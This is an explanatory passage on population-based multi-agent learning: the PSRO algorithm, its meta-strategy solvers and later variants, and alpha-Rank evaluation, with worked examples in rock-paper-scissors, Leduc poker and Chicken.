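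In a two-player zero-sum game, the solver can compute an equilibrium of the empirical game exactly with a linear program. If $U_{kj}$ is player 1's average payoff when their policy $k$ meets the opponent's policy $j$, the program finds the weights $x$ that make the worst case as good as possible:

$$\max_{x,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_k U_{kj} \ge v \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_k x_k = 1, \quad x_k \ge 0.$$

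Researchers still use this formulation. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies it in a version of PSRO that uses language models, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the same solver-oracle loop. Other solvers suit other games. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) uses α-Rank, and *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses equilibria in which players can coordinate their choices.

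The simulation step takes much more compute as the number of players grows. When each player goes from 10 policies to 11, a two-player table needs 21 new entries and a three-player table needs 331. Every entry is an average over many matches.

### Four older methods as special cases

Lanctot and colleagues called their approach "unified" because several existing methods are PSRO with a particular meta-strategy. If the opponent has $K$ finished policies and one still in training, each method in the table weights those $K+1$ policies differently. The policy in training comes last in each list of weights.

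| Method | Weights | The new policy trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$ | the opponent's current policy, which is also learning |
| Iterated best response | $(0, \dots, 1, 0)$ | the opponent's latest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | $(1/K, \dots, 1/K, 0)$ | all finished policies equally |
| Double oracle | equilibrium of the empirical game, then 0 | the opponent's equilibrium mixture |

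Fictitious play, a method from 1951, responds to the opponent's average play so far. It fits the scheme because each round adds one policy, which counts as one play. If training produces the same policy twice, the population holds two copies, so that policy gets twice the weight.

### Rock-paper-scissors from a population of one

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the meta-strategy matters. Suppose the population contains only rock, the oracle computes exact best responses, and the solver returns a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. The game is symmetric, so one population can serve both players.

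| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the empirical game | NashConv in the full game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 2 | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | 2 | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | none does better |

In the second round, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so the equilibrium of the two-policy game puts all its weight on paper, and the oracle finds scissors. With all three actions in the table, the equilibrium plays each with probability one third. Every action earns zero against it, so the algorithm stops.

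NashConv does not improve between the first two rounds, because either player could gain 1 by switching to paper against rock or to scissors against paper. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in other games the equilibrium of the empirical game can get worse from one round to the next, and in the worst case it keeps getting worse until the last round.

Iterated best response also adds paper and then scissors, so its population contains all three actions by the third round. But it trains only against the latest action, so it adds rock in response to scissors, then paper in response to rock, and cycles forever while NashConv stays at 2.

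Fictitious play converges, but slowly. After rock and paper, the best response to an even mixture of the two is paper again. Paper and scissors then tie as best responses, and if the oracle returns scissors, it returns scissors in the following two rounds as well. The population now has six policies, with weights of one sixth on rock, one third on paper and one half on scissors, and its NashConv is one third. Double oracle found the exact equilibrium with three policies.

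### Projected replicator dynamics

Lanctot and colleagues argued against using an equilibrium solver, despite this evidence in its favour, for the same reason that independent learners do badly with strangers. An equilibrium often gives most policies in the population no weight, so a new policy never meets them in training and may do badly in the parts of the game that they lead to. With more than two players, or in general-sum games, the new policy may also adapt to one particular equilibrium among many. Fictitious play, by contrast, spreads its weight across policies regardless of how good they are, so it can waste rounds producing the same response again, as it did with paper.

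As a compromise, they gave each of the $m$ policies in the population a probability of at least $\gamma/m$, where the exploration parameter $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They tried this minimum with three solvers that treat each policy as a single action. Two of them, regret matching and Hedge, were standard algorithms. Hedge gives a policy exponentially more weight as its accumulated payoff grows. The third, projected replicator dynamics, was new.

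It starts from the replicator equation, under which policies that do better than average gain weight. The solver takes a small step of size $\delta$ in that direction and then applies a projection $P$:

$$x \leftarrow P\Big(x + \delta\,\frac{dx}{dt}\Big).$$

If the step leaves any policy's probability below the floor, $P$ moves the distribution to the nearest one that meets the floor. Otherwise $P$ changes nothing. Lanctot and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$.

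In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, the population is rock and paper. If $\gamma = 0.4$, the floor on each policy's weight is 0.2. Replicator dynamics moves weight from rock to paper until rock reaches the floor, so the mixture is 0.2 rock and 0.8 paper. Against it, scissors earns 0.6, paper 0.2 and rock −0.8. The oracle still finds scissors, but a fifth of its training games are against rock. In a larger game, training against old opponents stops a new policy from forgetting how to handle them. If the floor were so high that rock had more than a third of the weight, paper would again be the best response and the round would add nothing new.

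According to Wellman and colleagues, the floor also limits how much the mixture can change between rounds, so a new policy is less likely to lose what the previous one learned.

### Deep cognitive hierarchies

PSRO as described trains its policies one round at a time, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, and used it for the laser-tag results. The name comes from a model of human reasoning in which people at each level respond to a mixture of people at the levels below.

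The user fixes the number of levels $K$ in advance, and all levels start training at the same time. For $n$ players this takes $nK$ processes, each training one player's policy at one level against a mixture of the opponents' policies at lower levels. The policies at level 0 play at random. Each process periodically saves its policy to a shared disk and loads the latest saved versions of the others. These copies are always slightly outdated, so the result only approximates PSRO.

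The parallel version also drops the payoff table. Each process keeps a running estimate of how well each policy has done and updates it from sampled matches, one policy at a time. The exploration floor is essential here because a policy that is never sampled never gets an updated estimate.

A full table for $n$ players with $K$ policies each has $K^n$ entries, while the parallel version needs storage proportional to $n^2K^2$. For five players with ten policies each, that is 100,000 table entries against about 5,000 stored items, although this count treats a whole neural network as one item. The parallel version saves no storage for two players. With many players, it probably reduces simulation more than storage, since no process has to simulate every combination of policies.

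Adding levels brought diminishing returns. On the largest laser-tag map, the loss with strangers was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the top-level policy without the mixture. Its losses were 14.7%, 27.0% and 11.8% from the smallest map to the largest. They concluded that the mixture matters during play as well as in training. This holds on the two smaller maps, but on the largest the single policy lost less than the mixture's 15.0%.

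### Leduc poker

Laser tag has no known equilibrium to compare with, so Lanctot and colleagues also tested the methods on Leduc poker, which is small enough to compute NashConv exactly. The deck has two each of jack, queen and king. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives a private card, and there is one round of betting before a shared card appears and another after. The agents could choose any of the three betting actions at every turn, legal or not. An illegal choice brought a penalty of 14 and was replaced with a random legal move, so the agents had to learn the rules along with the strategy.

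PSRO and its parallel version were compared mainly with neural fictitious self-play, which approximates fictitious play with neural networks. Both reduced NashConv faster at first, in the two-player and the three-player game, but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended closer to equilibrium. The parallel version levelled off earliest in the two-player game, possibly because its processes trained against outdated copies. Projected replicator dynamics with $\gamma = 0.4$, a high floor, reduced the parallel version's NashConv the most.

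The order was reversed against three fixed opponents: a player who acts at random, the average policy from 500 iterations of CFR, and a version of that policy that always takes its most likely action. PSRO and the parallel version earned more than neural fictitious self-play against them. The researchers had tuned neural fictitious self-play separately for NashConv and for some of these matches, so poor settings probably don't explain its lower winnings.

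The CFR opponent is hard to exploit. Its NashConv in the two-player game was 0.064, so even a perfect player could win only about 0.03 chips per hand from it, averaged over both seats. Results against it therefore mostly measure how little an agent loses. The random player is a better test of exploitation, and the deterministic version of CFR probably is too, because its actions are predictable.

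Lanctot and colleagues thought PSRO did better here because its oracles train specifically to exploit the policies in the population. A policy trained against many opponents can also infer from the betting which kind it is facing, and adjust during the hand. Neural fictitious self-play is designed only to find the safe equilibrium policy.

They attribute the weaker convergence to PSRO mixing over whole policies, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average policy with separate probabilities for each decision. A PSRO player draws one policy at the start of the hand and follows it to the end. Suppose the population has two policies, one that always bets and one that always passes, and the meta-strategy gives the first a weight of one third. The player then bets a third of the time, whether it holds a jack or a king. If equilibrium requires betting a third of the time with a jack but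 half the time with a king, no weighting of these two policies can achieve it, and the population needs another policy.

In principle, PSRO loses nothing by mixing this way, because any policy in a game with perfect recall is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic ones. To compute NashConv, Lanctot and colleagues converted the mixture into a single policy, with the same kind of weighting that CFR uses for its average policy. Here $\sigma_k$ is the probability of policy $\pi_k$ in the meta-strategy, and $\eta_k(I)$ is the probability that the player's own actions under that policy lead to information state $I$:

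$$\pi^{\sigma}(I,a) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k\,\eta_k(I)\,\pi_k(I,a)}{\sum_k \sigma_k\,\eta_k(I)}.$$

This takes many policies. PSRO ran for at most 20 epochs in these experiments, so it had only about 20 weights to adjust in a game with hundreds of information states. Individual policies can randomise, but best-response training does little to push them towards the right proportions. The shortfall is greatest late in the hand, because only a few of the policies reach that stage with any frequency. Extensive-form double oracle, a 2021 variant, avoids the problem by mixing separately at each information state.

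## Later population methods: diversity, cost and games beyond zero-sum

PSRO has other weaknesses besides mixing over whole policies. Its new policies may be too similar, training them one after another is slow, filling in the payoff table takes more simulated games with each round, and Nash equilibrium is a doubtful target outside two-player zero-sum games. DeepMind's researchers produced three of the best-known variants that address these problems: rectified Nash response, neural population learning and joint PSRO. Most of the other variants came from universities.

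### Too little variety

When strengths form cycles, no policy is best, so it isn't obvious what a new policy should train against. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, took up this question at DeepMind. They write $\phi(v,w)$ for agent $v$'s result against agent $w$, for instance its probability of winning minus one half, so that $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. They prove that every such function splits into two parts:

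$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w).$$

In the bracketed term, which is the ranking part, each agent has a rating $f$ and results depend only on the difference in ratings. In the cyclic part $c$, each agent's results average to zero over all opponents, so wins against some come with losses to others. Averaging both sides of the equation over all opponents $w$ shows that $f(v)$ is $v$'s average result, up to a constant.

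*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the split with a small game, rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth strategy that beats the other three by a smaller margin. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

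Rock, paper and scissors each average −0.1, and the fourth strategy averages 0.3. The ranking part therefore gives the fourth strategy an advantage of 0.4 over each of the others and ranks those three equally. Subtracting this part leaves plain rock-paper-scissors, in which the fourth strategy ties with everything.

Self-play works on the ranking part, because an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. It fails on the cyclic part, where beating the latest version may mean losing to an old one. Training against the equilibrium mixture stops the cycling, but it can leave a new policy with nothing to learn. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate cyclic play with the disc game, in which each agent is a point on a disc and the payoff to $v$ against $w$ is $\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$. If agents A, B and C are equally spaced on a circle around the disc's centre, so that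 A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, their equilibrium mixture gives each a weight of one third. Because the payoff is linear in the opponent's position, playing the mixture is the same as playing an agent at the average position, which is the centre, and every agent scores 0 against that.

The three agents then already form an exact equilibrium, so a user who only wanted a safe mixture could stop. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that also contains strong replies to whichever opponent it faces. Their rule, rectified Nash response, gives each policy with weight in the equilibrium a successor, which trains only against the policies that its parent beats or ties with. In their phrase, agents should "play to their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". A's successor trains against A and B, whose average position is away from the centre of the disc, so its best reply is on the rim,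 30 degrees around from A. The successors of B and C move outwards in the same way, so the population covers more of the disc.

They tested the rule on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields, and on a smooth version of the game. The rule produced stronger populations than training against the equilibrium mixture, which did about as well as training against all policies equally. Self-play did far worse. Both games are highly cyclic, which suits the rule.

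It does badly on the four-strategy game. Starting from rock, it adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium plays each of the three with probability one third. Rock's successor then trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth strategy earns 0.4, so the oracle returns rock. For the same reason it returns paper and scissors for their successors, and the algorithm stops. Either player could still gain 0.4 by switching to the fourth strategy, so NashConv is 0.8. An ordinary best response to the full mixture would have found the fourth strategy, since everything else earns 0, but this rule favours specialists over a strategy that is better all round. McAleer and colleagues also found that the method rarely converged on random payoff tables.

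Bighashdel and colleagues list five later measures of variety. They report a criticism from 2023 that applies to several of them: a population can cover a wider range of payoffs without getting any closer to equilibrium. The researchers who made this point proposed judging a population by its least exploitable mixture instead:

$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \text{ over } \Pi} \text{exploitability}(\sigma).$$

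This number, population exploitability, is 0.4 for rock, paper and scissors in the game above. Adding a policy can never raise it, because all the old mixtures remain available. Their variant, PSD-PSRO, rewards a new policy for behaving unlike any mixture of the existing ones.

### Slow training

Deep cognitive hierarchies, the parallel version of PSRO, keeps training its lower levels, so the levels above them train against opponents that keep changing. McAleer and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found that it rarely converged in games with random payoff tables unless they carefully lowered the learning rate over time.

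Pipeline PSRO trains several policies at once and freezes them in order, starting with the lowest-numbered. Suppose ten policies are finished and there are three workers. The first worker trains policy 11 against the equilibrium mixture of the ten. The second trains policy 12 against the equilibrium mixture of the ten and the unfinished policy 11, and the third trains policy 13 against a mixture that may also include policy 12. When policy 11 stops improving, it joins the finished set, and a worker starts policy 14.

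The lowest unfinished policy trains only against finished opponents, as in PSRO, so PSRO's convergence guarantee still holds. The policies above it start training early, against an approximation of their final opponents. That approximation keeps changing, so three workers speed up training by less than a factor of three.

Pipeline PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the two earlier parallel methods in Leduc poker and on random payoff tables. McAleer and colleagues then tried it on Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego whose game tree has about $10^{50}$ nodes. It beat every earlier program, with a best win rate of 81%, but the researchers said those programs could not beat even intermediate human players.

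Neural population learning (NeuPL), which Siqi Liu and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, addresses the same problem by keeping all policies in one neural network. The network takes a description of the opponent mixture as an input and plays a reply to that mixture. It can use skills learned against one mixture, such as reading the board, against the others, so a new policy doesn't have to be learned from scratch. In a later version, DeepMind's researchers trained the network against randomly drawn mixtures so it could approximate a best response to any mixture of the population.

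*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) independently compares a shared network with separate ones on 13-card Goofspiel, using a Nash solver for both. After 19.2 million steps of play, population exploitability was 0.34 with the shared network and 0.58 with separate ones. After 153.6 million steps, it was 0.14 and 0.19, a gap about as large as the spread between runs. Sharing therefore helped most at the start, as expected if it helps by letting policies avoid relearning the basics.

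### The cost of simulation and best responses

Both methods speed up the oracle, but PSRO also has to fill in its payoff table. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate that when four players each go from nine policies to ten, filling in the new entries takes about 3.4 million games at 1,000 per entry, compared with roughly 10,000 games to train one best response.

PSRO can avoid filling in the payoff table by using games it plays anyway. While the oracle trains a new policy, it plays thousands of games against a mixture of the existing ones, and the results show which of them do well against it. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) raises the weights of those opponents in the mixture as training goes on. The learner and the mixture keep adapting to each other until the mixture approaches the least exploitable one that the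 population allows. A single training run produces both the meta-strategy and the best response to it. Zhou, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and colleagues reported that the method cut running time 50-fold and data use 10-fold on Kuhn and Leduc poker, at similar exploitability. Anytime PSRO, published the same year by McAleer and a group that included Marc Lanctot, works in nearly the same way.

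The least exploitable mixture can also be a better opponent to train against. Suppose the population in the four-strategy game is rock and paper. Ordinary PSRO would train against pure paper and add scissors, but a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper is much harder to exploit. The best response to this mixture is the fourth strategy, which earns 0.4, while paper and scissors each earn 1/3. The fourth strategy is also the equilibrium of the whole game.

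As the population grows, the learner plays fewer games against each opponent, so the weights become less reliable. Liu and colleagues, at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, therefore cap the population at about 30 policies. They record training results in a rough payoff table, and when the population reaches the cap, they sort the policies into layers. The first layer contains the policies in the table's equilibrium, the second contains those in the equilibrium of the remaining policies, and so on. They then discard the policy with the smallest weight in the last layer. This method can keep a policy that has a poor average result but beats a strong rival, whereas removing the policy with the lowest average would drop it.

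PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this method on Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long on two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long on three-player Goofspiel. These savings are far smaller than the four-player calculation suggests. The method was also less exploitable than its best rival in both two-player games, though only slightly so in Leduc poker. The comparison is slightly biased toward the method, because Liu and colleagues combined it with a variety bonus in Leduc poker and with the least exploitable mixture in Goofspiel, having found that the other combination did not help. They also note that without an accurate payoff table it is hard to decide which mixture to play once training ends.

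Training the best responses also takes many games, because each player's oracle plays separate ones. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, from three Dutch universities, instead has all players play the current mixture once and trains each player's new policy on that one set of games. This worked in Kuhn poker, where the shared games cover every situation, but failed in Leduc poker, because a best response often leads to situations that the current mixture rarely reaches, so the shared games contain little data about them.

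The remedy was to let each player follow its half-trained new policy with probability $\delta$ while gathering data. With $\delta = 0.5$, the method came close to PSRO's NashConv in Leduc poker after 100 rounds, using half as many training games. It needed half as many because both players learned from the same games, so the possible saving grows with the number of players. Training the players separately every tenth round closed the remaining gap and took about 10% more games. The researchers also prove that the result is within $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ of equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is the oracle's error and $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. This bound guarantees nothing at $\delta = 0.5$, the setting that worked best, because the second term then equals $R$, the most a player could gain by changing policy.

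A third way to save effort is to add fewer useless policies. Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Qiyuan Lab in Beijing, prove that no solver that looks only at the payoff table can avoid them in every game. For any such solver and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all $N$ first. Their method, Global PSRO, judges a policy by what it does for the whole population:

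1. Draw several mixtures over the population, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random, and train a response to each.
2. For each response, estimate what population exploitability would be after adding it.
3. Add the response that gives the lowest estimate, together with the strongest opponent found while making that estimate.

Training and testing so many candidates separately would take too much computation, so a single network plays all the responses, as in NeuPL, and another plays the opponents that test them. The table gives estimated population exploitability on 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. The step counts include the extra testing.

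| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, Nash solver | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, α-Rank solver | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSD-PSRO, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

Global PSRO ended with about a third of the exploitability of its nearest rival, although NeuPL was ahead early on. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random in smaller games, much of the advantage disappeared, so the selection step matters more than the shared network. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with a Nash solver did slightly better, probably because a handful of policies already represents the whole game well. Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues had recommended to keep new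 policies from overfitting, was the worst solver on this game for all three families of method.

### Games beyond zero-sum

Global PSRO and the simulation-free methods rely on a least exploitable mixture, which is much harder to compute outside two-player zero-sum games. It is also unclear whether this mixture is the right target in those games. In Chicken, for example, a driver gets 1 for going while the other stops, and loses 100 in a crash. If each driver plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, both go and they crash.

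In 2021 Luke Marris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed joint PSRO, which replaces Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal draws a combination of actions from a known distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player only their own part. Nobody gains by refusing. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le 0.$$

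A traffic light is such a signal for Chicken. Half the time the first driver sees green and the second sees red, and half the time the reverse. A driver who sees green knows that the other has to stop, so going earns 1 instead of 0. A driver who sees red knows that the other is going, so going too would lose 100. Nobody crashes, and each driver earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

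The conditions on $\sigma$ are linear, so a solver can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently in any payoff table, and any average of two correlated equilibria is another one. An average of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium. If each driver independently averages their strategies from the two one-sided equilibria, both go a quarter of the time and each loses 24.75 on average. Because averages of correlated equilibria are also correlated equilibria, a solver can apply a rule that always picks out exactly one, and everyone who applies that rule to the same table gets the same answer. Bighashdel and colleagues report that joint PSRO chooses the one that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_a \sigma(a)^2$.

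The rule's unique answer may still be a poor one. In Chicken, it gives about one third each to "first goes", "second goes" and "both stop", and about 0.33% to a crash. The rare crashes exactly cancel the gains, so each driver earns 0 on average, no more than by always stopping. A rule that maximised the drivers' total payoff would choose among the equilibria with no crashes. Players also need a shared signal, which a group of strangers may not have.

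The solver in the PSRO loop now returns probabilities for combinations of policies instead of a separate distribution for each player. A player can infer something about what the others will do from its own recommendation, as a driver can from a traffic light, so the oracle trains a separate response for each policy that might be recommended to that player. Another version uses coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow the signal before they hear it. It needs less computation because it trains only one response per player. Marris and colleagues prove that each version converges to its corresponding kind of equilibrium. DeepMind's researchers later combined the algorithm with NeuPL.

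Bargaining is also general-sum, but its difficulty lies more in the order of moves. A payoff table loses that order because it records only how whole policies do against each other. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) replaces the table with a small game tree. Each branch stands for a whole neural-network policy, which the player follows until the next decision point in the tree. Adding every new policy at every decision point would produce 3,000 to 4,000 information states after five rounds, so the method adds each one at a fixed number $M$ of points, favouring those where it gains the most.

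The main test, developed at the University of Michigan, is a negotiation over five to seven items of three types. The two players value the items differently, and neither knows the other's values. Each also has a private outside offer to fall back on if the talks fail, and may reveal whether that offer is high or low. They take turns proposing a split for up to five rounds. The tree version came closer to equilibrium than PSRO with a table, even when $M$ was 1, and worked best when $M$ was 4 or 8.

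A tree also allows a stricter target than Nash equilibrium, which can depend on an empty threat, such as walking away from a deal worth 6 to take an outside offer worth 2. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. Konicki and colleagues found that training new policies against subgame-perfect equilibria reduced the players' regret faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria, even when they scored the final result as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Under that scoring, the difference over 25 runs per setting was significant for $M=4$ ($p=0.007$) and $M=8$ ($p=0.006$) but less consistent for other values of $M$. Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria built on empty threats make poor training targets because they are easy to exploit in the full game, but had not yet tested that explanation.

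## α-Rank: ranking agents whose strengths form cycles

PSRO and its variants use a payoff table to choose training opponents. The same table can also rank the finished agents. The usual tool for ranking is the Elo system from chess, which gives every agent one number $r$ and predicts results from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}.$$

Rock, paper and scissors each beat one rival and lose to the other, so Elo gives all three the same rating. It therefore predicts an even chance in every match, although rock never beats paper. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) point out in *α-Rank* that adding copies of a weaker agent to the pool also raises an agent's Elo rating.

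Another option is to score each agent by its weight in a Nash equilibrium of the table. This works for two players in a zero-sum game, but with more players or general-sum payoffs an equilibrium is hard to compute, and a game can have several that rank the agents differently. Omidshafiei and colleagues, at DeepMind, Columbia University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, instead developed α-Rank, which simulates a population in which successful agents spread and scores each agent by the share of time the population spends playing it.

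### From a rare mutant to a ranking

The model has one population of $m$ individuals for each player, or a single population if the game is a symmetric two-player game. Each individual follows one strategy, which here means one of the agents under evaluation. At the start, everyone in a population has the same strategy. Then one individual mutates, switching to another strategy at random. Mutations are so rare that the new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next mutation in any population, so only two strategies compete at once.

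Strategies spread by imitation. The model repeatedly picks two individuals from the population, and the first copies the second's strategy with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the second earns. The parameter $\alpha$, called the ranking intensity, sets how strongly payoffs affect imitation. At $\alpha = 0$ the probability is 1/2 regardless of payoffs, and at large $\alpha$ individuals almost always copy a better strategy and almost never a worse one.

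Now let $\Delta$ be the mutant's advantage over the residents. At every step, the number of mutants is $e^{\alpha\Delta}$ times as likely to go up by one as down by one. The probability that a single mutant takes over, called the fixation probability, follows from adding up these odds over all population sizes:

$$\rho = \Big(1 + \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} e^{-l\alpha\Delta}\Big)^{-1} = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}, \qquad \text{or } \rho = \frac1m \text{ if } \Delta = 0.$$

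Between mutations, the whole system is in one of a finite number of states, each a strategy profile that lists one strategy per population. Only one population changes at a time, so with $|S^k|$ strategies for player $k$ there are $\sum_k (|S^k|-1)$ possible next profiles. Writing $\eta$ for one divided by that number, the transition matrix is

$$C_{s,s'} = \begin{cases} \eta\,\rho_{s \to s'} & \text{if } s \text{ and } s' \text{ differ in one player's strategy} \\ 0 & \text{if they differ in more than one} \end{cases}$$

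and the remaining probability in each row is the chance of staying put. At any finite $\alpha$ even a bad mutant occasionally takes over, so the system can get from every profile to every other. It therefore has exactly one stationary distribution $\pi$, the solution of $\pi C = \pi$ whose entries add up to 1. The entry $\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time spent in profile $s$, and sorting these shares gives the ranking. To choose $\alpha$, the user starts with a small value and raises it until the ranking stops changing.

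### Rock-paper-scissors, fair and biased

Take rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1, a single population of 50 and $\alpha = 0.1$. If a paper mutant appears among rock players, paper earns 1 and rock earns −1, so $\Delta = 2$ and

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-0.2}}{1-e^{-10}} \approx 0.18.$$

A mutant with no advantage would take over with probability 1/50, or 0.02. A scissors mutant among rock players has $\Delta = -2$ and takes over with probability of about 1 in 100,000. The population therefore moves from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. These three transitions are equally likely, so the population spends one third of its time on each strategy, and α-Rank reports a three-way tie. The Nash equilibrium also gives each strategy a weight of one third.

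They differ once the payoffs are uneven. Suppose rock now beats scissors by 2 instead of 1. If a player uses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $(p_R, p_P, p_S)$, the opponent's three actions earn $2p_S - p_P$, $p_R - p_S$ and $p_P - 2p_R$. All three are zero at $(1/4, 1/2, 1/4)$, which is the new equilibrium. Paper is played most because it beats rock, which now wins more against scissors.

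In α-Rank, the only change is that a rock mutant among scissors players now has an advantage of 4. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes over with probability 0.33 instead of 0.18, so the population leaves scissors sooner and the scores are 0.39 for rock, 0.39 for paper and 0.22 for scissors. But when $\alpha$ is large, every better mutant takes over almost surely, whatever the size of its advantage. At $\alpha = 1$ the scores are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31, and as $\alpha$ grows further they approach one third each. Omidshafiei and colleagues show the same effect in a more uneven version of the game, where the equilibrium is (1/16, 5/8, 5/16) but the α-Rank scores are again one third each.

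### Markov–Conley chains

α-Rank uses large values of $\alpha$ because its purpose is to describe where learning ends up, and its creators argue that learning often doesn't end up at a Nash equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, in which strategies that do better than average gain share, the two players of matching pennies circle the equilibrium forever. With two players and two strategies each, learning paths that do not settle down can only cycle, or do something close to it. With three or more strategies, the path can be chaotic, so that nobody can predict it for long.

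Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore looked for a description that covers cycles as well as fixed points, and found one in a theorem that the mathematician Charles Conley published in 1978. Suppose Alice simulates a learning process on a computer that makes a tiny rounding error at each step, and Bob chooses the errors. If Bob can bring the simulation back to its starting point however small the errors must be, that point is chain recurrent. Two chain recurrent points belong to the same chain component if Bob can steer the simulation from each to the other in this way. Conley's theorem states that every point either belongs to a chain component or is only passed through on the way to one. In matching pennies, the whole space is a single component, because Bob can use the errors to move from any loop to the next.

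Chain components are hard to compute, so α-Rank approximates them using a response graph. The graph has a node for every strategy profile and an arrow from one profile to another if a single player can make that change without lowering their own payoff. A sink component is a group of profiles that no arrow leaves and within which following the arrows can lead from any profile to any other. A Markov–Conley chain is a random walk on a sink component in which each player's improving moves are equally likely.

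In matching pennies, the four profiles form a cycle, which is the only sink component. In Chicken, where two drivers each choose to go or stop, the arrows lead from "both stop" and "both go" to the two profiles in which exactly one driver goes, and each of those two is a sink component. A sink component with a single profile is always a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Chicken's third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise, does not appear in the graph.

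Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that replicator dynamics have a finite number of stable end regions, where a learner stays even after a small disturbance, and that each region contains at least one Markov–Conley chain. They also prove that the α-Rank model converges to these chains as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The sink components are easy to find once the payoff table is available.

A game with several sink components still has a selection problem, because a walk that reaches one never leaves. α-Rank gets a unique answer by keeping $\alpha$ finite, which lets the population occasionally escape. In Chicken it gives each of the two sink profiles a score of 0.5. These scores fairly describe many pairs of drivers over a long time, but they don't determine which driver in a particular pair should go.

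### Whether the size of a win should count

At large $\alpha$, an agent that beats another by a narrow margin gets the same credit as one that always wins. This is a flaw for someone who wants to know what to play. In the biased game, an opponent who always chooses rock earns an average of 1/3 per game against a player who uses α-Rank's scores as a mixed strategy, but 0 against the equilibrium strategy. Omidshafiei and colleagues accept this, since they present α-Rank as descriptive, showing which agents survive, and Nash equilibrium as prescriptive.

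Later theory partly supports the description. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that in a zero-sum game the region where replicator dynamics ends up depends only on which outcomes each player prefers, not on the exact payoffs. The proof also shows how to find this region from the response graph, which this line of work calls the preference graph. The plain and biased versions of rock-paper-scissors have the same graph, so α-Rank's result that all three strategies survive is correct for both games.

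But the share of time each strategy gets does depend on the payoffs. Under replicator dynamics in a symmetric zero-sum game, the growth rate of strategy $k$ is its payoff against the current mixture. In the biased game, the population circles the equilibrium and no strategy's share approaches zero, so each growth rate averages to zero in the long run. Every strategy therefore earns zero against the average mixture, which is the equilibrium $(1/4, 1/2, 1/4)$. α-Rank gives each strategy one third because it assumes that the population holds only one strategy between mutations and that better mutants always take over.

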